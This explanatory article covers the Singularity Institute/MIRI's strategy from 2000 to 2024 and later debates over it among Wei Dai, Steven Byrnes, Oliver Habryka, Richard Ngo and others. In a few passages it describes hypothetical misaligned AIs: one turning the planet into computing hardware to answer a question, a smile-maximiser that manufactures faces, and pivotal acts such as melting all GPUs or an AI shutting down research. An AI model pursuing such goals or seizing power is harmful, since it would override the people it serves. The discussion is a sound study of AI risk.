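# Early AI Safety Strategy and the Objections Raised at the Time

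## The Singularity Institute and its strategy from 2000 to 2024

The branch of AI safety concerned with AI more capable than humans owes much to a small American non-profit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded in July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to treat the alignment of superhuman AI (making it pursue the goals people intend) as a technical problem.

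The institute and the online community around it had to choose a strategy when there was no superhuman AI to study. They made some large choices early, heard objections to many of them at the time, and later reversed several. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) reopened one of the oldest of these disputes, arguing that the institute's plan of about 2013 to build a world-altering AI was bad even given what people knew then.

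### Friendly AI and the intelligence explosion

The institute's reasoning starts from an idea of the British mathematician I. J. Good. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* records his 1965 prediction that people would have nothing further to invent once they had built an "ultraintelligent" machine, provided it was docile enough to explain how they could control it. Designing machines takes intelligence, so a machine that did it better than its human designers could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the process might run far past human ability. This is called the intelligence explosion. The takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and a "hard" takeoff leaves humans no time to react.

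In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* and the emails that followed, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) disagreed about how superhuman programs were likely to be developed. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the institute, thought superintelligence would be easier to reach by letting early versions of a program help develop later ones. Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, pointed out that most useful superhuman programs had instead come from people working out the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware.

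If an intelligence explosion is possible, much depends on what the first such machine is trying to do, and a goal that looks harmless can be disastrous when a machine pursues it literally. Tallinn's example was an AI that only answers questions and whose single goal is to answer a hard one correctly. More computing power would help it find and check the answer, so it might convert the whole planet into computing hardware. It could do this without malice, because its goal left out everything else its makers cared about. Karnofsky replied that a program could simply report its conclusions, as Google Maps proposes a route without driving the car. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later, had a more basic doubt. He thought the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI seemed so vague that they might not apply at all to what actually happened.

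The institute called its remedy "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a 2001 design document, Yudkowsky used the capitalised word "Friendly" to mean benevolent. MIRI (2013) later defined a Friendly AI as "a stably self-improving AI with humane values". Much of the difficulty is in keeping those values stable, because an AI that rewrites its own code could change its goals with any rewrite.

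That left open which values to give the AI. In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought better and were more the people they wanted to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. MIRI's *2013 in Review* lists related earlier work by philosophers including John Rawls and Peter Railton. Nobody knew how to compute these extrapolated wishes, and in its 2013 strategy the institute classed the extrapolation of human values among the problems too confusing to state clearly, let alone solve.

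An AI that carried out humanity's extrapolated volition would be a sovereign AI, meaning it would act on its own judgement across the whole world and into the far future. A task AI, a more modest design, does only the specific jobs its operators set, though it may far exceed human ability. In the institute's discussions, the main job was usually a pivotal act, a single large action that ends the period in which somebody else could build an unsafe AI. One commenter on Dai's post recalled people at the institute discussing whether to melt all GPUs, the chips that run most AI.

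The institute moved from the sovereign design to the task design during the 2010s, though the date is uncertain. Another participant in the thread tentatively guessed 2016. By November 2018 the change appeared in the institute's own papers. A footnote in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes the aim of the research as AI that can safely "perform limited tasks" and sets aside "a full CEV-class autonomous AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI with a human-like breadth of ability). The timing matters for judging the critics, because a good argument against a sovereign AI may not apply to a task AI.

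### People, forums and money

Yudkowsky was 20 when the institute began and had been writing about superhuman AI since 1996. He was more or less the entire institute until 2004. Much of the early discussion took place on SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), a mailing list that opened in February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI, transhumanism and threats to human survival. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) described it as a "topic focus" rather than a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics.

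In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on rationality, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The book seems to have turned into the Sequences, a long series of blog posts that he finished in April 2009. He wrote many of them for Overcoming Bias, a blog that the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006, and in February 2009 he used them as the initial content for a new site, LessWrong. The institute recruited on LessWrong, and much of the criticism appeared there too. Wei Dai, in *everything-list and the Singularity*, called the site effectively "owned" by Yudkowsky.

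The four critics who recur in this history all knew the institute. In 2004, Dai, who had founded a mailing list on the philosophy of possible worlds in 1998, began arguing against the plan to build a Friendly AI, but he also attended the institute's decision theory workshop in 2010 and contributed heavily to that research. Hanson debated the intelligence explosion with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and the two later turned the exchange into a book. Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Paul Christiano worked on the institute's mathematics as a research associate in 2013, later joined OpenAI, and became the best-known advocate of prosaic alignment, the attempt to align AI built with known machine-learning methods.

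The institute had little funding in its first decade. The investor Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000 in the winter of 2005–06 and remained an important funder until 2015. Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 five years after Thiel's first challenge. At the end of 2013 the institute had five full-time staff, one of whom, Yudkowsky, was a researcher. Its funding grew once Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to create out of GiveWell, took up AI safety. Open Philanthropy gave the institute $3.75 million in 2017, and by 2020, eight years after Karnofsky's refusal, it was providing more than half of what the institute spent. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) puts Open Philanthropy's support for that year at $4.38 million and the institute's total spending at a little over $7.4 million.

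### Changes of course

The institute has described the phases of its strategy in a series of documents. The fullest account is the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, in which MIRI reviewed its whole history.

- 2000: The founders set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.
- About 2003: Yudkowsky had decided that this assumption was wrong, and the institute turned to the problem of making such AI safe.
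- About 2006 to 2012: It put most of its effort into building communities concerned with human survival and with clear reasoning.
- 2013: It cut back public outreach and made the mathematics of Friendly AI its main work.
- 2017: It shifted its main effort to a new, engineering-heavy research programme, most of which it kept unpublished.
- 2020: It announced that this programme had "largely failed" and began to look for another plan.
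- 2023 to 2024: It made policy and public communication its top priorities, with the aim of an international halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

The institute was already thinking about an AI's character before its first change of strategy, around 2003. The founders' tax filings gave their original mission as to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and the 2001 design document discussed whether a new mind would be helpful or hostile. Around 2003, the institute gave up the belief that intelligence alone would make an AI moral.

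Later versions of the mission statement moved away from building smarter-than-human intelligence. The 2007 version added the aim of fostering a research community, and the 2010 version spoke of improving humanity's chance of surviving new technologies. In 2013 the institute's purpose became to "ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact". The statement listed building such an intelligence last among the means, qualified by "as necessary". Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director, explained in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) that this phrase was a compromise. Yudkowsky usually spoke of the institute, or something equivalent to it, as the builder, while Muehlhauser hoped it would not need to be.

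Muehlhauser gave practical reasons for the turn to mathematics in the same year. Groups at Oxford and Cambridge had taken up public outreach and had prestige the institute could not match. Good strategy research was hard to buy because few people could do it and nobody had clearly written up most of the existing analysis. A well-defined mathematical problem, by contrast, could interest people who did not share the institute's worries. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, for example, commented on one draft result within hours of the institute posting it. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Muehlhauser added that somebody had to start making technical progress "since no one else will".

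Muehlhauser estimated that the institute published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its earlier years together. This comparison makes 2013 look somewhat more productive than it was, since the earlier total came to a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) had likewise described the previous 12 years as largely movement-building.

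The programme of 2017 was more ambitious. Modern AI systems are produced by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps to improve its performance, and they are hard to interpret. MIRI wanted a different foundation for AI that would be as broadly useful but transparent from the start. By December 2020 neither Yudkowsky nor Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, had enough hope in the project to keep it at the centre of their work. Soares could not say whether it had failed because of its execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. MIRI also remained "quite pessimistic" about most of the alternatives that other researchers were pursuing. By the end of 2024 MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research.

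### The bets

Muehlhauser's 2013 essay includes a short version of the case for the institute's work, which the philosopher Nick Beckstead had suggested without necessarily endorsing it. The argument starts from the premises that, to a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters, and that this future is far more sensitive to how machine intelligence unfolds than to anything else. There is therefore supposed to be a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence unfold better. The final premise is that Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do this, so the same presumption applies to it. Muehlhauser called this final premise the most dubious and least explored part of the argument.

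Most of the bets that critics attacked were part of that claim. For years Yudkowsky thought a small team, either the institute or a close equivalent, should build the first superhuman AI. The institute also had to weigh other options, and in 2004 Dai urged it to publicise the dangers of unsafe AI and to plan for intelligence amplification, which means making humans smarter before anyone builds a superhuman machine. From 2018 its policy was to keep most new results secret. In its research, the institute long favoured decision theory and the logic of self-modifying agents over the learning systems that companies were building. It aimed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work until 2023, when it turned in earnest to governments and the public.

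All of these rested on forecasts of how fast the takeoff would be, who would reach smarter-than-human AI first, and when. MIRI (2014) expected smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner". When the institute polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away.

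## Three verdicts on the early strategy

The current argument over these bets grew out of a 2025 essay on relying on other people's judgement, *The problem of graceful deference*, by the former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. He wrote that Yudkowsky was the best strategic thinker on the danger from AGI, but that the people around Yudkowsky had still deferred to him too much. Benson-Tilsen thought this led them to put too much effort into technical research and too little into "social victory", meaning convincing everyone not to build AGI. Dai replied that it was strange to call Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker, because his main strategic choices had seemed to Dai like obvious mistakes even at the time.

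That exchange and the ones around it produced three verdicts. Dai thinks the institute's errors were visible at the time. Several others think its bets were defensible given the alternatives, even where they failed. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks safety researchers who joined the AI companies made worse mistakes than the institute did.

### The errors were visible at the time

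Dai made five charges against Yudkowsky in the comments on *The problem of graceful deference*:

- He aimed for "technological victory", in which his side would make the world safe by building the right AI, and he did not worry enough that this would inspire others to try the same thing.
- He thought a small team could win a race to superhuman AI while also carrying the burden of making its AI safe.
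- He expected progress to come too quickly, given how hard the problems were. Dai's example was decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Yudkowsky worked on it himself, and Dai considers it still far from solved about 16 years later.
- He wrote and spoke so confidently that others deferred to him too much, and he did not explicitly push back when they did.
- He concentrated on one danger, a takeover by a misaligned AI, and he still plays down or ignores many others.

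Dai said he had argued against these mistakes in posts and comments at the time. The record is clearest for the plan to build a Friendly AI, which he first criticised in 2004. The charge about confident writing is harder to check because it concerns how readers responded.

Dai argued in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* that his objections would hold even if aligning a superhuman AI were easy, because a small team could still miss dangers it did not know to look for, and would still be taking world-altering power without most people's consent. He was anticipating the natural defence that nobody knew then how hard alignment would be, so the attempt was worth making in case it turned out to be easy. If he is right, people could have rejected the plan without foreseeing that the institute's research would fail.

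Dai suggested that Yudkowsky was good at working out and explaining the background to strategy, and that readers had wrongly inferred that he was also good at choosing a direction. These take somewhat different skills. A person can explain the background well and still miss a crucial consideration, or judge badly even when all of them are known.

Dai suggested to Benson-Tilsen several possible reasons why so few others had objected. Yudkowsky might have been right, given what people knew at the time. Noticing the mistakes might have taken a rare strategic mind. Or readers might have had a blind spot, perhaps from a halo effect (admiration for someone's real strengths colouring judgement of everything else they do), from Yudkowsky's confident writing, or from something else. The answer bears on Dai's own verdict, because mistakes that only a rare mind could notice would hardly have been obvious.

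### The bets were defensible

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended the institute in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* because nobody else had. He had not been around at the time, and he described his comment as about three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. As he understood the case for the plan, its supporters already thought it was very bad but that every other plan was worse. To answer that case, Dai needed to show that a particular alternative was better, not just list the plan's faults.

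Byrnes also thought that any project to build superintelligence would have most of the same faults. A project run jointly by governments, like the European physics laboratory CERN, would still have to improvise its ethics and would still overlook hidden dangers, and a few key people would probably still end up in a position to seize enormous power. If the project paused to wait for the world's agreement, someone else would build superintelligence in the meantime.

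All this assumes that somebody will build superintelligence. Byrnes acknowledged that if the alternative is for nobody on Earth to build it, the argument depends on whether that is feasible. He took Yudkowsky's present view to be that the world could delay it by a decade or two at best. Dai agreed that he should have named an alternative, and gave one he had proposed years before. He wanted to produce more exceptionally intelligent people, by cloning or embryo selection, and try to delay AI until they grew up. Byrnes doubted that this would help, since today's geniuses mostly do not work on making AI safe. His demand for a comparison is fair, but it does not by itself justify the plan. A reader who thinks a long delay was possible can accept everything Byrnes says about method and still side with Dai.

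Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defended the institute's conduct more than its plan. After rereading the old discussions, he accepted that there had been a real debate, in which some people argued for simply building a Friendly AI and against human intelligence amplification, which now looks to him like a much better bet. But many of them had also said they were unsure whether tackling the problem directly would work, and that they would change course if it did not. The institute did so when its confidential research failed. Habryka gave Dai some credit for being right about this, and thought Yudkowsky lost little credit because he had always allowed a substantial chance that Dai's view was right.

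Dai was less impressed by the changes of course. He thought that Yudkowsky's willingness to change his mind probably put him ahead of 99 per cent of humanity, but that each change could take years and the new position was often seriously wrong as well. Dai counted the sovereign Friendly AI as Yudkowsky's second idea and the task AI as his third. He also pointed to places where Yudkowsky had expressed little doubt, such as a statement that he would not "flinch from" trying to solve all the philosophical problems of Friendly AI by himself. Both descriptions could be accurate, since Yudkowsky could have been unsure which strategy would work and still too sure of his own philosophy.

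Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, thinks a race to build a Friendly AI is necessary and that people can try to ban unfriendly AI at the same time. She was replying to Dai's complaint that the field had inherited from Yudkowsky the idea that its main plan should be a race to build a Friendly AI before someone builds an unfriendly one. By a race she meant solving alignment as fast as possible, in cooperation with others. She had signed a public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe.

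Another commenter objected that a main plan takes resources away from everything else. Kosoy accepted that there are trade-offs, but argued for both technical research and work towards a ban because each yields less as more people do it. She also expected that even a successful ban would only give technical research more time to solve the problem. This is a better defence of the wider community than of the institute, which had few staff and in 2013 chose mathematics over outreach.

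Benson-Tilsen's position overlaps a good deal with Dai's. He agreed that Yudkowsky had been somewhat overconfident about solving Friendly AI. He also protested that his whole essay was a complaint about deference, and Dai conceded that he had partly misread it. They disagreed about the baseline. Benson-Tilsen thought Dai was comparing Yudkowsky's community with an imagined, better version of itself, when he should have compared it with a world that had no such community. Yudkowsky had worked on the problem for more than 20 years and had written much of the strategic background that drew others to it. Through LessWrong, he had probably also done more than anyone else to make social victory possible. Benson-Tilsen thought that Yudkowsky was the best strategist available, but that people still deferred to him too much.

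Benson-Tilsen then asked who had predicted, in 2006 or 2010, that explaining the danger clearly would attract talented people who would then try to build AGI. One commenter pointed to Roko's basilisk, a 2010 episode that began with a LessWrong post about a future AI that might punish people who had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction helped make the idea famous, and the commenter thought this should have taught him that a warning can make a danger exciting. But the commenter admitted to not having seen this at the time either, and argued instead that a strategic error is an error even if nobody could have spotted it. That may be true, but the commenter was no longer arguing that the error was visible at the time.

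Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee speaking for himself, made a stronger claim about one part of the strategy, MIRI's work on agent foundations (the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents). He called it "a slam dunk at the time" because the team produced a lot of good research. That supports the choice of subject but leaves open whether anyone should have planned to build an AI on the results.

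### The worst error lay elsewhere

Ngo now works on agent foundations, so he has a stake in its reputation, though he was fairly dismissive of it during his first five years in the field. But in his retrospective, *What just happened?* (2026), he concludes that events have vindicated Christiano, who predicted a much slower takeoff than Yudkowsky did. He also accepts, citing Dai, that MIRI was trying to build an AGI itself, but he thinks its plan was much less harmful than what came later, because of the way it would fail.

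The institute planned to solve agent foundations before taking the dangerous step of building a powerful AI. If the mathematics proved too hard, the work would end with some theorems and no new AI. If it succeeded, the researchers would understand agency far better and could revise the rest of the plan accordingly. Ngo told Dai that this kind of plan "failed gracefully", unlike throwing money and computing power at systems that nobody understood.

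Events fit that description up to a point, since the institute dropped its 2017 programme without having built anything dangerous. But because the plan stopped at its first stage, it gives no evidence about how the last stage, the one that worries Dai, would have gone. In the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he called it lucky, in a way, that Yudkowsky's ideas for building an AI were so far from working. If they had almost worked, he thought, MIRI itself would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

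Ngo calls the worse kind of failure "pessimization", the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals. He means that people pushed in the wrong direction, not that they brought about the worst possible outcome. Many people in the field wanted alignment research to advance faster than general AI capabilities. By his account, those who went to OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic mostly advanced capabilities, for instance by developing methods that led to ChatGPT.

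*What just happened?* offers two causes. The first is that individuals justified their work by its marginal effect, the difference that one person's contribution makes given what everyone else is doing. The future could go in so many ways that people can nearly always find one in which the work they already want to do would help. The second is that the community did not catch these rationalisations, because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and had a strong habit of assuming good faith. Ngo includes himself in this. He discovered that he had once voted down a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, and he thinks he did it because he was scared of alienating OpenAI.

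Ngo finds much less of this reasoning at MIRI. In 2015 Soares said its research was guided by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler. A researcher can pursue that question without any account of marginal effects. Ngo also credits MIRI for its later secrecy, which he sees as a sacrifice it made for fear of speeding up AI.

His main accusation is about trust. He is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend should not have great power, and neither should communities that fail to hold them to account. He says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, because judging that would take large-scale forecasting that he cannot do reliably.

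Ngo blames Open Philanthropy as well. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million, eight times what it gave MIRI that year, in exchange for a board seat for Karnofsky. Karnofsky had taken about eight years to share MIRI's concern about AGI, largely because it lacked impressive endorsements, and he then gave most of his money to prestigious institutions. Dai thought Ngo had left out an error that lasted about as long. For years MIRI had been planning to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher, and Dai thought a larger grant in 2016 would have paid for the attempt.

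The comparison that Byrnes demanded of Dai is also a problem for Ngo. One commenter suggested that capabilities outran alignment because they were much easier to advance, and that drawing attention to AGI was always going to make some people race towards it. If so, it is unclear whether any feasible strategy would have gone much better. Another commenter, replying to *What just happened?*, said that researchers get almost no credit for restraint. In early 2023, this commenter's research group discussed how giving language models space to think would make them more capable, but wrote nothing about the idea. The group later struggled to keep people and raise money. Restraint was possible, but it put the group at a disadvantage because the field mostly rewarded other things.

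### Where the verdicts part

The participants disagree about what the plan was. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai first wrote that MIRI had planned to build a Friendly AI "to take over the world", then softened this to "world-altering" after Habryka objected. Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, thought their plan was to make technical progress, create a public field that could contribute, and improve the judgement of key decision-makers. He allowed that the confidential years might have been different. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different plans, and that Yudkowsky, who had the most influence, was also the keenest to build something himself.

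The answer may depend on the year. For 2013, the evidence is Muehlhauser's published remark about who Yudkowsky expected to build AGI. When Ngo asked for evidence that the plan was still in place in 2016, Dai had less. He knew of no clear retraction until much later, and a former researcher had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious push towards AGI.

Byrnes and Ngo are both sympathetic to the institute, but they disagree sharply about whether it had better options. Byrnes defends it by arguing that somebody was going to build superintelligence, so the institute might as well have tried to do it first and more safely. Ngo condemns nearly the same reasoning when AI companies use it. He wants people to act as if they were choosing for many others in a similar position, which would make them slow to join a race because it would happen anyway. His defence of the institute therefore depends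 on its putting understanding first, and would not cover a team that had skipped ahead. Dai thinks that delay and intelligence amplification were better options from the start.

Ngo also doubts that Dai's objections are specific enough to be useful. If humans in general are bad at strategy and philosophy, every plan is suspect, and Ngo could not tell which of his own conclusions he should change. He called the objection close to a general-purpose sceptical argument. Dai answered that this kind of scepticism had led him to criticise the institute's plan when most of LessWrong supported it, and to turn down investing in Anthropic when few others did. He said he used it only to decide where to look for errors, and had then named specific ones. The five charges partly support him. The claim that a small team could not make its AI safe and also finish first was specific enough for the institute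 to act on. The claim that Yudkowsky neglected other risks is less useful unless someone names those risks.

*The problem of graceful deference* and its comments contain some first-hand testimony about why the objections did not persuade more people. Dai asked Benson-Tilsen whether the cause had been youth, a human wish to defer, or a salary from an organisation that Yudkowsky had founded. Benson-Tilsen said he had seen the salary as more of an obligation not to defer. He agreed that people like to defer, partly to stay in step with their group, and he thought that becoming an expert on even one of the strategic questions would take a career, which a newcomer has not had. Dai thought that people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have studied these questions first.

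The deference was also hard for outsiders to see. When people asked Benson-Tilsen in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he gave them a chain of reasons about what kinds of agent are possible and how to set an AI's values. He now wishes he had told them he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did.

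## The plan to build a Friendly AI with a small team

Dai's case against the institute depends on his account of its plan, which people who spent years around its researchers dispute. Documents from 2000 to 2013 support what he says about Yudkowsky, who intended from the institute's first years to build a Friendly AI and still thought in 2013 that a small, careful project should do it. The evidence is weaker for the institute as a whole, because by 2013 its executive director doubted that it would ever build one.

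### What the documents show

The earliest documents describe the plan most plainly. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky proposed starting an AI industry. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note that this might be unnecessary and that the institute did not plan to develop its AI by open-source methods. The plan now centred on a seed AI, a program that can improve itself, "designed by a private research team".

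In a July 2001 email, *Re: question for the singularity institute people*, Yudkowsky wrote that coding an AI would take deep understanding from everyone on the team. He thought a part-time volunteer might write a clearly separable piece of the program, but only as a member of a closed-source project. The next month, in *Milestones for GISAI*, Yudkowsky (2001) gave the SL4 mailing list his first two milestones. The parts had to work in isolation, and then they had to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought, with every step planned in advance. These milestones suggest that the group meant to build an AI itself, not only to advise others.

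A commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* cited the Singularity Institute's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) to show that Yudkowsky had the plan from the start, but it is weaker evidence than the emails, which show whom he had in mind to build the AI. It describes at near-book length what a Friendly AI would need and how Yudkowsky thought someone should build one, as background to a set of guidelines that any developer could have followed.

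Another commenter on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* linked to a video of Yudkowsky that went online in 2011, though the recording may be older. According to an AI-generated summary in the same thread, he says that someone has to build a Friendly AI and that "someone" is "us". In 2012 the institute was still preparing for a team of its own. The LessWrong post *Building toward a Friendly AI team* listed practical steps such as creating an endowment for core researchers and asking experienced heads of research groups how to run an advanced technical team.

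Muehlhauser's remark about the expected builder, in his 2013 essay for MIRI, suggests the same. Yudkowsky explained the plan more fully that October, at a meeting Karnofsky had called because he kept hearing about MIRI decisions that seemed to him bad strategy. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky describes the mission as "just go do it", because civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem by itself. He had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project 30 years later and handing over results that would make its AI safe.

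But Yudkowsky also told Karnofsky that the work had to happen in a project that had, from the beginning, taken the danger far more seriously than existing AI projects did, though not necessarily "in MIRI's basement". He said that if he learned the US National Security Agency had a secret Friendly AI project well ahead of MIRI's, this would refute his observation that nobody else was working on the problem. He had never been confident that the observation would hold. He was therefore more committed to this kind of project than to having MIRI run it.

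In a 2013 reply to Dai's post *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that MIRI was still years away from recruiting a Friendly AI team. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that it should ever try to build one. He thought the chance that a non-profit would succeed before the rest of the world built AGI was "pretty slim", and that MIRI's value probably lay elsewhere. He suggested that Dai had perhaps written the post for Yudkowsky, and Dai agreed.

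### Habryka and Taylor on who was to build it

People remember the later years differently. Habryka's objection to Dai's wording led to a long exchange with Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, in the comments on *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*. Taylor pointed to MIRI's writing on task AI and pivotal acts. She said MIRI had at the very least been advising others to think seriously about using an aligned AI to take over the world, on the grounds that the world was otherwise doomed. She had once suggested at MIRI that an AI could make billions of dollars instead, and her colleagues replied that a pivotal act had to be much bigger than that.

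Habryka did not think this showed that MIRI meant to act itself. MIRI had published the articles openly, and their advice would be useful to anyone who ended up building such a system. Their examples included uploading human minds and temporarily preventing hostile superintelligences, which did not sound to him like taking over the world. He saw a huge moral difference between trying to seize power and advising a legitimate group that was going to build a very powerful AI anyway.

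Taylor answered that the articles themselves acknowledged a great concentration of power. People at MIRI had also expected a sudden jump in capability, after which even a limited and inefficient AI could be far ahead of every competitor, concentrating power further. But she had not said that MIRI planned to build the system in secret, and she thought it unclear how much influence MIRI believed it had. Habryka could not rule out that MIRI had also planned to build one.

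The two disagreed less than the length of their argument suggests. The articles show what MIRI wanted somebody to do, and Taylor's memories show that its researchers thought they needed an aligned AGI to do it. Neither shows who would have run the AGI. A third participant, who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2015, remembered a plan somewhere in between. Researchers would prepare the concepts in advance so that, when the AI field came close to AGI, someone could use them to build a minimal AGI able to shut down AI research.

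Dai mainly criticized the period before 2013, for which the evidence is better. He found it interesting that a fact everyone on LessWrong had known 12 years earlier now took effort to document.

### The case for a small, careful team

Supporters of the plan believed that somebody would eventually build superintelligence, so it mattered a great deal whether the builder was careful. That could be an argument for giving good safety methods to whoever was ahead, but Yudkowsky had technical reasons for thinking this would fail.

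He set them out in the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published. He stressed the danger that an AI rewriting itself might corrupt its goals without noticing. An AI can notice a false belief when its predictions fail, but it has no similar way to notice a wrong goal, since an AI that maximises paperclips does not count this as an error. Testing would not reliably catch the problem either, because a superintelligent machine would operate under conditions that nobody had been able to test.

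Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI whose goal is to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by making them happy, and it may do so thousands of times in a row. Once it is powerful enough to manufacture smiling faces directly, it stops making anyone happy. Its programmers have misunderstood the AI, which could tell the difference between happy people and smiling faces all along. Yudkowsky concluded that designers had to constrain, from the beginning, the parts of the system that control self-modification, and he was pessimistic about adding Friendliness to an AI that somebody else had already built.

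Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the meeting, thought there was more of a sliding scale, in which the more technical safety research people did in advance, the later a developer could add its results. Amodei suspected that many badly designed AIs would fail at ordinary tasks before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI has to work to be safe, but he saw no reason why an unsafe AI could not work.

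The team had to be careful from the start, and it was to be kept small because safety knowledge might also help careless developers. In 2002, Yudkowsky guessed in *Re: AI:This is how we do it* that Friendliness would take 10 per cent of the effort of building a seed AI. By 2013 he thought the goal system was 10 per cent of the work on a Friendly AI and the other 90 per cent was building the rest of the machine to an unusually rigorous standard. Most of what the team learned would therefore be about how to build an AI.

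Karnofsky wanted the subject to become a large academic field, and Yudkowsky said he would be much more enthusiastic if he could see how humanity would survive that. He could not picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. This was his best argument against working in the open. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until they were ready, often with governments taking control of it, but this did not remove the difficulty.

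The plan also needed some protection against the team's own mistakes. Carl Shulman, whom the institute paid for years to work mostly on strategy, made the main argument in 2011. He expected a team that was otherwise as good as possible to adopt very high standards of proof and to recognise its own limits and biases. One of the main reasons for having a small team was so that it could abandon research it could not show to be safe, which Yudkowsky called "halt, melt, and catch fire". A company with investors or an army with rivals might find it much harder to stop.

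### The objections up to 2013

In an early published criticism, *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) called the institute's failure to recognise the importance of the political process a fundamental error. *Creating Friendly AI* had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable" and argued that government regulation was unnecessary anyway. Hibbard's objection that safety should not depend on the builders alone did not require knowing how hard Friendly AI was.

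Dai, who had in 2004 urged the institute to consider other approaches, argued on LessWrong in 2011 that an attempt to build a Friendly AI on Yudkowsky's ideas looked infeasible. He thought it would increase the risk of an unfriendly AI without making a good outcome much more likely, so people should look for alternatives, such as intelligence amplification. As he understood it, the institute's standard answer was that it was too early to decide, and that a team should first investigate whether the design was feasible and safe, then go ahead or give up.

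Karnofsky's critique of May 2012 concerned the final stage of the plan. His first objection was that an AI set to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if very able people had designed the goal with care. More careful design would not fully remove the danger, because a powerful machine would still be acting on a theory that might contain a mistake. In the 2013 conversation he again questioned whether anyone would have to specify a goal and then tell a machine to maximise it. He expected many opportunities for testing and discovery first.

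That same month, Dai responded to the standard answer he had heard from the institute. In *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?* he argued that even studying feasibility was risky unless the researchers were unusually rational. They might overestimate their abilities. After years of developing the theory, they might be unwilling to waste that work, or might have become attached to being Friendly AI researchers. Even if most decided to stop, a few could leave and use the dangerous knowledge to start their own AGI project. Shulman's safeguard assumed that the team would be able to stop, and Dai questioned how to assemble such a team.

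Several commenters proposed ways to organise such a team. One mentioned a group writing software for NASA whose testers had a semi-antagonistic relationship with its programmers, and another suggested giving two groups the same question and comparing their answers. These are sensible precautions, but another commenter pointed out that a project with few safeguards would find enough money sooner and work faster, so it would probably finish first.

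Dai made the same point to Muehlhauser in 2013, saying that every reasonable idea so far would at least double the resources the project needed and slow it down relative to people who did not care about Friendliness. Muehlhauser had no special answer and hoped the matter would become clearer as the situation developed. He also defended work on Friendly AI as a way to find out how hard the problem was and how much of it MIRI could hand to others. When asked what strategic information this work had yielded so far, he said it had yielded very little because MIRI had not been doing it for long.

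Dai made his most developed objection in August 2013, in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (Dai, 2013). He started from Shulman's claim that a good team would demand very high standards of proof. He then took the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar attempts have turned out rather than by the details of its plan. Philosophers have often made progress, but they have fully solved virtually none of their significant problems. A design for a Friendly AI would contain many philosophical assumptions, some of which might then govern the world forever. Given that history, Dai could not see how a team would ever prove such a design safe, and he saw no point in aiming to build one if people could already foresee this problem.

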